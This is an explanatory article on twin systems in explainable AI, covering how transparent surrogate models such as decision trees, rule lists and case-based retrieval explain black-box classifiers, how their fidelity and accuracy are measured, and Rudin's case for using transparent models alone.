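# Twin systems: explaining a black-box classifier with a simpler, transparent model

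## What a twin system is and where the idea came from

A twin system is a pair of models that work on the same problem. The black box makes the predictions, but people cannot see how it arrives at them. The twin is simple enough for people to inspect and is used to explain the black box's predictions. The idea belongs to explainable AI, the field that studies how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. The twin is also called a surrogate, proxy or white box in that field.

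Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, illustrate a twin system with house prices. A neural network accurately predicts a house's price from features such as its size, location and number of rooms, but doesn't explain the prediction. The twin searches the same records of past sales for the most similar houses, using weights taken from the network to determine which features matter most to similarity. The explanation is that the predicted price is this high because very similar houses sold for about as much. This works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the weights reflect what the network computes, and the person reading the explanation knows enough about houses to see why the retrieved ones are comparable.

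The output can also be a category, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. A model that assigns categories is called a classifier. People want the second model when they have a use for the reasons behind a decision, as an applicant does when the bank refuses a loan. Burkart and Huber (2020) remark in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that an applicant whose loan is approved will probably never ask for a detailed explanation.

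### The models in a pair

The black box is usually a neural network or a random forest. A neural network consists of layers of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees into one.

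The twin is usually a simpler method. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features, such as whether income is above a certain amount, and each branch ends in a leaf that holds the answer. A rule set consists of "if this, then that" statements. Any decision tree can be rewritten as rules, though some rule sets can't be rewritten as a tree. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored cases most similar to the new one and takes their majority label or average value, without building a model in advance. It is the usual retrieval step in case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions.

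Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed ways of combining neural networks with decision trees, point out that a neural network stores its knowledge in parameters spread over a vast number of connections, so inspecting them gives little insight into how the network reaches an answer. A random forest is opaque because its answer depends on all of its trees together, even if each tree is legible. Li and colleagues describe such ensembles as gaining performance but losing interpretability. A single tree is easier to read because a reader can follow one path from the top to a leaf and see every test that led to the answer, and a linear model shows how much each feature added or took away.

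These advantages last only while the model stays small. Burkart and Huber cite a demanding standard from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, that a person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. Their example of a readable class of models is decision trees of depth three, which contain at most seven tests. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik allowed their trees 15 tests. On one of their problems, recognising the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, a conventional algorithm grew trees that averaged 155 tests. A reader can still follow a single case down a tree of that size, but can hardly take in the whole tree.

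Similar cases, too, become unreadable when each has many features. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) gives the example of a case with 30 or more features and suggests showing only the five most predictive. Lipton also points out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a network's performance, and a weight on a feature that nobody understands explains little.

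These numbers are working choices, not tested limits on human understanding, so *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) places the threshold between readable and unreadable systems on a spectrum of complexity. A model's family doesn't determine whether it is readable either. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists small neural networks with hand-set parameters as white boxes, along with linear models and decision trees.

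### A definition in five parts

Keane and Kenny wrote their definition for one particular pairing, a neural network with a case-based reasoning system. It has five parts:

- Two techniques: the system combines a neural network with a case-based technique, typically nearest-neighbour search, because it has to be both accurate and interpretable.
- Separate modules: the two run independently, side by side.
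- Common dataset: both work from the same data.
- Feature-weight mapping: some description of what the network has learned, usually the weights of the features, carries over into the step that retrieves cases.
- Division of labour: the network delivers the predictions and the cases explain them.

The last two conditions account for most of the exclusions. Many hybrid systems use a neural network to extract features or weights and a case-based module to make the prediction. Keane and Kenny call these pipelines and exclude them because their cases don't explain the network. They also exclude several systems for forecasting sea temperatures, oil spills and red tides, in which a network and a case-based module both make predictions but neither is meant to explain the other.

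Two years later Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, loosened the definition. "Feature-weight mapping" became "functionality mapping": what carries over may now be the importance of features, or merely the network's predictions, and it may guide the adaptation of cases as well as their retrieval. The division of labour now covers three kinds of explanatory case, which the authors illustrate with a farmer whose model predicts a grass yield of 23 tons for the coming week. A factual explanation points to a similar week two years earlier that yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual one names a change that would alter the outcome: with twice the fertiliser, the yield would reach 28 tons. A semi-factual one names a change that would not: even with twice the fertiliser, the yield would still be 23 tons. (The last two are alternative illustrations and could not both be true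 of one farm.)

Allowing twins that use only the network's predictions was the larger step, because they need no access to the inside of the network. Keane and colleagues accept that a counterfactual method based only on predictions will always be approximate.

It also brings the definition close to surrogate modelling, which most of the field practises. Burkart and Huber describe this as the optimisation problem of choosing, from a class of readable models, the one whose outputs differ least, on average, from the black box's over a chosen set of inputs. The twin's fidelity is how often its outputs match the black box's. This formulation keeps three of Keane and Kenny's five parts: the two techniques, their separation and the division of labour. The common dataset becomes optional, since any sample that represents the black box's inputs well enough will do. The mapping is reduced to a list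 of inputs and outputs.

Actual systems depart from the 2019 definition in different ways. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN grows a decision tree by querying a trained network, and it supplements the training data with artificial inputs. The algorithm in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) can start without any dataset. It records the black box's answers as cases come in, groups cases with the same answer into boxes, and breaks up and rebuilds a box when a new answer contradicts it. *IOTA* (2026) describes the usual pairing of a black box that predicts and a white box that interprets, but in its own design the white-box module also feeds corrective knowledge into the predictor, which makes it a hybrid system rather than a twin system under the 2019 definition.

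In the broad sense, a twin is any transparent model paired with a black box to explain it. Keane and Kenny do not insist on the narrow sense. Their overview treats the case-based twin as one kind of proxy model, alongside decision trees and local linear models, and allows for other pairings.

### Two lines of descent

The older line of work is rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained neural network into rules or trees that people can read. By December 1995 there was enough of this work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to review it in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presented one method of the time for deriving if-then rules from a network.

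Li and colleagues classify this work by how much of the network's internal structure the methods use. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's internal units and connections, while pedagogical methods learn only from its inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik chose the pedagogical approach because they were dissatisfied with the decompositional one. Many earlier methods required a special architecture or a special way of training. Others assumed that each hidden unit behaves like an on-off switch, and in Craven and Shavlik's own earlier tests such algorithms typically produced rule sets far too complex to comprehend. A method that only queries the network has no such requirements, so *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) presented TREPAN as applicable to a trained network "or any other learned model".

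That generality remained useful after newer models replaced the networks Craven designed it for. But according to Li and colleagues, an ordinary decision tree, which could approximate a network with a few hidden layers, is not expressive enough to approximate a deep network.

The second line of work pairs neural networks with case-based reasoning. Researchers first combined the two in 1989, but Keane and Kenny find no true twin system before 1999, when two groups developed the idea separately. Shin and colleagues at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology paired networks with case retrieval, first on semiconductor yield data, and explicitly said that they used the network to predict and the cases to explain. They also recognized that feature weights can be derived from a network in many ways, and compared four of them. Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles proposed explaining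 a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia by finding the past patient who produced the most similar activity in its hidden layer. They didn't report detailed results or trials with users.

A third group, largely at University College Dublin, worked on the problem in the mid-2000s without citing the Korean work. Nugent and Cunningham altered the features of a case, collected the network's outputs for the altered versions, fitted a linear model to those outputs, and used its coefficients to weight the search for similar cases. LIME, a widely used method published in 2016, fits local linear models in much the same way. According to Keane and Kenny, the LIME paper does not cite the Dublin papers.

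Keane and Kenny, themselves at University College Dublin, pieced this history together between January and March 2019. They ran five Google Scholar searches and checked the titles and abstracts of the 1,102 papers returned. They kept 379, read 90 in full, and found 34 that described true twin systems, only 21 of them distinct. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases made a model more interpretable to people. The count of 34 depends on their own definition, and they searched for networks paired with cases, so the survey doesn't cover rule extraction. Still, they make a good case that researchers kept reinventing the method because they did not know one another's work.

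### Global and local twins

A global twin is a single model meant to match the black box on all cases, while a local twin is meant to match it only near one case. In Burkart and Huber's formulation, the fitting problem is the same for both, but the global twin is fitted over the whole training set (or a representative sample) and the local twin over the neighbourhood of one case.

For a bank's loan classifier, a global twin might be a decision tree with a dozen tests that reproduces most of the classifier's decisions. An auditor could read it as an outline of the bank's lending policy. A local twin might be a linear model fitted around one refused applicant, in which existing debt carries the largest weight. It would not help explain the decision about an applicant in very different circumstances, for whom length of employment might matter more.

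The case-based literature also uses "global" and "local" to describe feature weights. A global method applies one set of weights to every case, and a local method computes a new set for each. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) propose a method that retrieves cases by their feature contributions, the amounts by which each feature moves the network's output on one case. They class the method as local because the contributions differ from case to case. Keane and colleagues later described the resulting twin as a single proxy for the entire network, which makes it a global twin with local weights.

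### Describing how a model works and justifying its answer

Work on case-based reasoning has long distinguished two kinds of explanation: transparency, which describes how a system reached its answer, and justification, which gives grounds for thinking the answer is a good one. For the house, a transparent explanation would trace how the network combines size, location and rooms to produce the price. The list of comparable sales is a justification, because it would support the price equally well if the network had reached it another way.

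Kenny and Keane say their own method is arguably "much closer to justification than transparency". But later in the same paper, after showing how retrieved images can account for a network's classifications, they write that twin systems potentially provide transparency as well. Keane and colleagues went further in 2021 and took the close match between the twin's predictions and the network's as evidence that the twin had captured the network's decision process.

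The first, more cautious placing fits the method better. The weights come from the network, so the choice of cases carries some information about which features count. But comparing a house with its neighbours is the twin's procedure, and a different procedure can produce the same answers. The same problem applies to a decision tree fitted to a black box's answers, though it is easier to overlook because a tree reads like a description. The tree describes exactly how it reaches its own decisions, but the black box may decide differently. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* argues that, in government, even citizens who can invoke a right to explanation get a local approximation from a black box, not the exact causal path to the decision.

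## How fidelity, accuracy and simplicity are measured and traded

A twin's explanations are of little use if it often gives different answers from its black box, so people who build twins measure the agreement between the two first. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik judged TREPAN's trees by fidelity to the network, accuracy and comprehensibility, and researchers still use these three criteria. Fidelity and accuracy have exact formulas, while the measure of comprehensibility depends on what researchers choose to count.

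### The formulas

Take $n$ test cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Write $B(x)$ for the black box's answer to a case and $T(x)$ for the twin's. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two match:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T(x_i)=B(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The twin's accuracy compares its answers with the true ones instead:

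$$A_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T(x_i)=y_i]$$

The black box's accuracy, $A_B$, has the same form. Some papers start from the mismatch, $1-F$. For example, *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method for extracting short rules from language models that classify text, defines fidelity as one minus the probability that the rule and the classifier disagree.

An evaluator can measure fidelity without knowing the true outcomes. A bank can compute it on last week's loan applications, years before it learns who will repay, but it can't compute accuracy until then. For both measures, the evaluator needs cases that weren't used to fit the twin, because a large enough tree can memorise the black box's answers.

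Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the black box makes mistakes, because fidelity means reproducing those mistakes rather than trying to correct them for the sake of accuracy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew this distinction for people who copy somebody else's model, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

### Putting a price on size

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) calls simplicity a practical proxy for transparency. Its measure depends on the kind of model. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mentions sparsity, tree depth and the number of rules or active concepts.

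Such counts compare poorly across kinds of model. In *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues used 67 benchmark data sets to test 12 ways of turning a random forest into something readable, counting splits in trees, conditions in rules and coefficients in linear models. One method, SLIM, grows a small tree with a separate linear model in every leaf. It looks compact because the count covers only splits, but a reader also has to take in the coefficients at each leaf. Another, GUIDE, often made no splits and so had a complexity of zero, even though it still contained a complete linear model. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a measure that covers splits, rules and coefficients together.

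Once there is a count, $C(T)$, the design goal is to minimise the mismatch plus a penalty on complexity. Yao and colleagues give a general version, which for a classifier becomes:

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{G}} \; \bigl(1-F(T)\bigr) + \lambda\, C(T)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of candidate readable models, and $\lambda$ is how much fidelity the builder would give up to reduce the twin's complexity by one unit. At $\lambda = 0$ only fidelity counts, and as $\lambda$ rises, the best twin gets simpler.

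A builder can also cap the size and look for the best match under the cap. Vidal and Ferry describe both versions in work on sparse linear regression, where some methods allow at most a fixed number of features and others charge for each one. Gao and colleagues turn the problem round. They fix a tolerated mismatch $\delta$ and look for the smallest twin that stays within it:

$$K^{*}_{\delta} = \min_{T \in \mathcal{G}} \{\, C(T) : 1-F(T) \le \delta \,\}$$

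Finding this minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Gao and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds on it. Any rule that meets the tolerance gives an upper bound, and an exhaustive search of all rules with one or two variables can raise the lower bound by ruling out those sizes. The bounds met on three tasks. Matching 90% of the classifier's answers on the data used to build the rules required one variable for SMS messages, two for toxicity and three for formality.

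### Drawing the curve and choosing a point

The builder can solve all three versions of the problem with one curve. This involves fitting the best twin available at each of several sizes, measuring each twin's fidelity on fresh cases, and plotting fidelity against size. Suppose a black box has classified 1,000 cases, and trees of five sizes match it as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Tests in the tree | Cases matched | Cases gained per added test |
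|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | – |
| 3 | 860 | 30 |
| 7 | 920 | 15 |
| 15 | 940 | 2.5 |
| 31 | 950 | 0.6 |

A builder who allows at most ten tests takes the seven-test tree. If the builder instead allows a mismatch of up to 6%, the smallest tree that qualifies has 15 tests. A third option is to stop adding tests when the reduction in mismatched cases per added test falls below a chosen threshold. Any threshold between 2.5 and 15 leads to the seven-test tree. That range is wide because the curve bends sharply at seven tests, so the builder doesn't need to set the threshold precisely.

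The penalty can exclude options that a cap would select. Suppose a five-test tree matches 880 cases. A straight line between the three-test and seven-test trees passes through 890 at five tests, so the five-test tree lies below the line and no value of $\lambda$ will select it. Someone who can show readers at most five tests would still want it.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) draws such curves for rules extracted from small neural networks, adding the rules in order of how many training cases each one covers. With no rules, the list predicts "no" for every case, so the curve starts at the fidelity of that constant prediction. On census data about income, the complete list has 12,802 rules and always matches the network, by construction. The 553 rules that apply to at least one training case match it on 99.2% of the test cases, though that is still too many rules for a person to read.

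A larger twin can be less faithful than a smaller one. In one of the simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, a method that picks the most typical tree from the forest produced trees with up to 671 splits, and these matched the forest's predictions less well than any other method's output. If another twin is both smaller and more faithful, the builder can reject the larger one without deciding how much fidelity to trade for simplicity.

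Among the remaining candidates, Mairhöfer and colleagues advise taking the simplest stable model that is "not meaningfully worse" than the more flexible ones. They also report an adapted Akaike information criterion, which sets the penalty for complexity automatically. It adds two points for every split, condition or coefficient to $n$ times the logarithm of the mean squared error on the true outcomes. With 1,000 test cases, one more split improves the score if it lowers the squared error by 0.2%. With 100,000 cases, 0.002% is enough. That may be sensible for prediction, but a larger test set doesn't make a tree easier to read, so the penalty for complexity in an explanation has to be based on what its readers can manage.

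### How fidelity and accuracy constrain each other

Take the seven-test tree again. It disagrees with the black box on 80 of the 1,000 cases. Suppose the black box is right on 900 and there are only two possible answers. Where the black box is right and the twin disagrees, the twin is wrong. Where the black box is wrong and the twin disagrees, the twin must be right, because only one other answer exists. Write $a$ for the number of disagreements on cases the black box got right and $b$ for the number on cases it got wrong:

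$$a + b = 80, \qquad \text{cases the twin gets right} = 900 - a + b$$

The twin is right on 820 cases if all 80 disagreements fall on cases the black box got right, and on 980 if they all fall on the black box's errors. A twin with 92% fidelity could therefore have any accuracy from 82% to 98%.

Suppose the evaluator checks the twin against the true answers and finds 850 correct. Then $900 - a + b = 850$, so $a - b = 50$. Together with $a + b = 80$, this gives $a = 65$ and $b = 15$.

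| | Black box right | Black box wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin agrees | 835 | 85 | 920 |
| Twin disagrees | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

For any two-class problem the same steps give

$$\frac{a}{n} = \frac{(1-F) + (A_B - A_T)}{2}, \qquad \frac{b}{n} = \frac{(1-F) - (A_B - A_T)}{2}$$

Each of the 15 corrected cases raises the twin's accuracy and lowers its fidelity to the black box. If the twin had repeated the black box's mistake on all 15, its fidelity would rise from 92% to 93.5% and its accuracy would fall from 85% to 83.5%.

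This also happens in practice. On survey data about contraceptive use, Lal and Mithal fitted a tree to a network's answers with a simplified version of TREPAN. The tree was right on 65.1% of test cases and the network on 64.7%, with a fidelity of 93.6%. By the formulas above, the tree departed from the network on about 3.0% of cases that the network got right and 3.4% that it got wrong. The 3.4% helps someone who wants to predict, but someone who wants to understand the network gets reasons for answers the network never gave.

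Neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative, so the mismatch is at least as large as the gap in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) states that, for any two decision makers, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong is at most one minus this gap. A twin that is five percentage points less accurate than its black box therefore can't have a fidelity above 95%.

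The accuracies of two models determine their fidelity only to within a wide range. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models with versions compressed by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), gives bounds on the share of cases that both models get right. This share is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one, and at most the smaller of the two. With accuracies of 90% and 85%, both models are right on 75% to 85% of cases, so fidelity in a two-class problem is between 75% and 95%. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a measure that locates the observed disagreement within its possible range. In this example, disagreement can range from 5% to 25%, so an observed disagreement of 8% lies 15% of the way up.

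With three or more classes, the twin can replace one wrong answer with another. The limits of 82% and 98% still hold, but a twin accuracy of 85% no longer fixes $a$ at 65, and $a$ can be anywhere from 50 to 65.

### Agreement by chance

When one answer is much more common than the other, two models agree on most cases even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the black box and the twin each say "no" on 90% of cases, as they might when screening for a rare disease. If their answers were independent, both would say "no" on 81% of cases and both would say "yes" on 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, rescales the observed agreement so that this level counts as zero:

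$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_{\text{chance}}}{1 - F_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

Out of 1,000 patients, the black box and its twin both predict "no" for 860 and "yes" for 60. They disagree on the other 80, 40 in each direction, so the twin's fidelity is 92%. Yet the twin flags only 60 of the 100 patients whom the black box flags. Doctors who mainly want to know why the black box flagged a patient would get no valid explanation from the twin for the other 40.

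*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa equals the probability of copying when a twin copies each of the black box's answers with a fixed probability and otherwise answers at random, with "yes" and "no" as frequent as in the black box's own answers. A kappa of 0.56 is therefore the agreement expected from a twin that copied 56% of the answers and guessed the rest.

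Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared AI recommendations from different providers and found raw agreement of 95.1%. But one category was so common that chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement, so kappa was only 0.29.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes the "chance" agreement used in kappa. It is calculated from an assumption about how the judges would answer if they had nothing in common, and other assumptions are possible. Gwet's AC1, which some statisticians recommend when one answer is rare and samples are small, puts chance agreement in the screening example at 18%, giving a coefficient of 0.90 instead of kappa's 0.56. *Multi-Label Agreement* warns against choosing between such coefficients after seeing which gives the higher score. For a twin that has to explain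 the rare answers, kappa is probably more useful than AC1, and the four counts behind it are more useful than either coefficient.

Kappa also has a ceiling below 1 when the two models give each answer at different rates. If the black box predicts "yes" for 10% of cases and the twin for 5%, they can agree on at most 95%. Chance agreement is 86%, so kappa can't exceed 0.64. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* gives a general limit of $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the gap between the two rates. For a gap of five points the limit is 0.90, but only models that give each answer about half the time can reach it.

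### Baselines and sampling error

A cruder check compares the twin with a baseline that always gives the black box's most common answer. In the screening example, answering "no" for everybody matches the black box on 90% of cases, with a kappa of zero and no tests to read. The seven-test tree removes only 20 of the baseline's 100 mismatches.

The baseline is much lower when the answers are balanced. In six two-class tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the most common answer matched 50.0% to 57.2% of the classifier's predictions. Their rules with 16 variables matched 88.8% on average, which removes about three quarters of the mismatches. Despite the lower fidelity, this is a far better result than the 92% in the screening example.

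A second baseline is a decision tree trained on the true answers, independently of the black box. Lal and Mithal trained such trees and measured their fidelity too. On the income data, the independent tree matched the network on 94.1% of cases, and the tree fitted to the network's answers matched it on 94.9%. Nearly all of that fidelity came from two reasonable models learning the same task. Fitting to the network mattered more on the contraception data, where it raised fidelity from 82.0% to 93.6%.

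Any figure from a finite test set also carries sampling error. For a fidelity of 92% on 1,000 randomly drawn cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000}} \approx 0.0086$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 90.3% to 93.7%. The 95% interval for kappa in the screening example runs from about 0.47 to 0.64. It is much wider because kappa's correction for chance agreement divides a small difference by another small number.

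Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for such intervals. The evaluator draws $n$ cases from the test set with replacement, recomputes the measure, repeats this many times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations, the interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. With few cases and very accurate models, the bootstrapped values were also too low.

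When two twins are compared on the same test set, the only cases that matter are those where exactly one of them matches the black box. In the table above, the 31-test tree matches ten more cases than the 15-test tree. Suppose there are 40 cases where only one tree matches, 25 for the larger tree and 15 for the smaller. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten, so these results don't show that the smaller tree is meaningfully worse.

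### Fidelity where the black box is wrong

People often want an explanation because they suspect a mistake. Overall fidelity is a poor guide to how well the twin matches the black box in such cases, because a good black box makes few errors. Lal and Mithal therefore compute fidelity separately on the test cases where the network is wrong. In the worked example above, the twin repeats 85 of the black box's 100 errors, so its fidelity is 85% on those cases, compared with 92.8% on the cases the black box got right.

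The difference can be much larger. On a data set about cars' acceptability to buyers, Lal and Mithal's TREPAN tree matched the network on 95.1% of test cases but on only 38.5% of the network's errors. The published rates fit a test set of 346 cars on which the network made 13 errors and the tree repeated five of them. On that reading, the tree disagreed with the network on 17 cars, nine that the network got right and eight that it got wrong. The tree was almost as accurate as the network (96.0% against 96.2%), but the two mostly failed on different cars. The tree trained independently of the network repeated six of the 13 errors (46.2%), so there is no sign that the TREPAN tree had learned anything about why the network fails.

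With only 13 errors, the 95% interval around five out of 13 runs from about 14% to 68%. But lower fidelity on errors is plausible. Lal and Mithal argue that many errors come from patterns that are rare or noisy in the training data, and a twin that learns from the same data would have trouble learning them. Gao and colleagues also report lower fidelity on errors, 66.2%.

Fidelity on errors also helps show whether a twin imitates the black box or is just accurate. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If a black box is 90% accurate, its twin is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, they would agree on 78% of cases in a two-class problem, but on only 15% of the black box's errors. A twin that repeats 85% of those errors is clearly doing more than solving the same task well. For a similar reason, *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*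 (2022), which compared repeated training runs of the same kind of network, reported disagreement on wrongly classified cases separately. Klein and colleagues study a version of kappa, called error consistency, that measures only whether two models are right and wrong on the same cases. In the worked example it is 0.64.

An evaluator can also break fidelity down by region. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees used as explanations, attaches a fidelity to every leaf: the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer on cases that end there. One leaf of the seven-test tree might hold 100 cases and match on only 60 of them, while the other leaves match on 860 of 900. The total is still 92%, but readers whose case lands in the weak leaf would know to distrust the explanation. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has built a general argument against explaining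 black boxes on the fact that such mismatches must exist somewhere.)

### When the output is a score

Many black boxes produce a number, such as a price or a probability of default, and an exact match is then too much to ask. The usual measure is the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, with the black box's scores in the place of the true values:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(B(x_i)-T(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(B(x_i)-\bar{B}\bigr)^2}$$

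The denominator measures how much the black box's scores vary around their mean $\bar{B}$, and the numerator measures how much of that variation the twin misses. A twin that matches the black box perfectly scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0. The measure therefore already compares the twin with a constant baseline.

Suppose the black box gives four loan applicants default probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the twin gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The squared differences between the two add up to 0.02, and the black box's squared deviations from its mean add up to 0.20, so $R^2$ is 0.90. If the twin instead adds 0.2 to every one of the black box's scores, $R^2$ drops to 0.20, even though the twin still ranks the applicants in the same order. The squared correlation would still be 1, because it ignores such shifts.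 *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which distinguishes agreement on outputs from attribution fidelity, uses the squared correlation because a simple linear recalibration could remove the shift. That is reasonable if people will only use the ranking. But if the bank refuses everyone above 0.5, the shifted twin would give the second applicant 0.6 and explain a refusal, when the black box's score of 0.4 means the bank accepts them.

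A high $R^2$ against the black box doesn't guarantee a high $R^2$ against the actual outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear twin to its predictions. The twin's fidelity, its $R^2$ against the network's predictions, was 0.92. Against actual costs, the network's $R^2$ was 0.87 and the twin's was only 0.67. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78, so the twin was not the best simple model of insurance costs.

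The size of that gap is a little surprising. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its predictions would be the same model as the best linear fit to the costs. The difference must come either from systematic errors in the network that the twin copied, or from the fitting and the particular sample. An experiment on one data set isn't enough to tell which.

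### Inputs unlike the test data

Fidelity is measured on a particular set of inputs and can fall when the inputs change. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to close nested brackets. They then simplified each network by compressing the internal vectors that determine which earlier brackets it attends to. Even with as few as four dimensions left, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, which is also a failure to match it. Both were simplified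 versions of the network itself, which one might expect to follow it more closely than a separate twin would.

Eshbaugh found a similar drop for a separate twin. He trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear twin to it. Fidelity was about 0.65 on homes from that range and 0.289 on the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes. Part of the drop may be due to the formula, since $R^2$ falls when the black box's scores vary less within a group, even if the twin's errors stay the same size.

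On the tenth with the highest incomes, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the twin predicted prices better than the network. Fidelity can be measured without true answers, so whoever runs a twin system can recompute it on every new batch of inputs. Here, that check would have revealed the problem at the low end of the income range but not the one at the high end.

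## Choosing between a transparent model alone and a black box with a twin

A twin that is nearly as accurate as its black box could make the decisions itself. Its explanations would then be exact, because people would be reading the model that decides. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should let transparent models make high-stakes decisions, and that adding an explanation to a black box perpetuates bad practice.

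### Rudin's case for the transparent model alone

According to Rudin, a readable twin must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the black box if the twin matched it on every case. (An unreadable twin can match everywhere, as Lal and Mithal's complete rule list does.) A twin that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases gives a wrong explanation on the other 10%. Rudin argues that people who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

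This argument is weaker than it looks because whoever runs both models can compare their answers on each case and withhold the explanation when the answers differ. The comparison can't detect a twin that gives the same answer for different reasons, and Rudin also has an argument about such twins.

Suppose a black box predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again, and doesn't use race. Race is correlated with both features in Rudin's data, so a twin could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that predicts arrest for black people. The twin would have high fidelity but give a false account of how the black box works. Rudin thinks that ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores,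 then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond the correlations with age and criminal history. She would call such twins "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin also claims that an accurate transparent model often exists. Random forests, neural networks and other methods produce models of very different forms, yet these frequently perform about equally well on the same data. A finite data set therefore seems to allow many models with nearly the best accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and it includes no method for finding the simple model. Vidal and Ferry conclude that accuracy alone can't justify a choice among such models, so a builder can pick a transparent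 one without losing performance.

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of a black box that a simple model can replace. It needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model from data on Broward County, Florida, that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
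- anyone with more than three prior offences

The CORELS rule list predicts no arrest for anyone its rules don't cover. Rudin reports that it and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. CORELS proved in less than a minute that no other rule list does better on its combined measure of error and length.

The shorter model is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. A judge who reads the rules can see what they leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this.

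Rudin herself mentions a limit to this example. Experts designed COMPAS by hand and, judging by its documentation, people could probably read it if the company published it. It is a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated, so beating it doesn't show that simple rules can match the best machine learning can do. Rudin bases that claim on other studies of recidivism, in which standard and transparent methods were about equally accurate, and on a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but transparent models predicted credit default just as well, and one won a prize.

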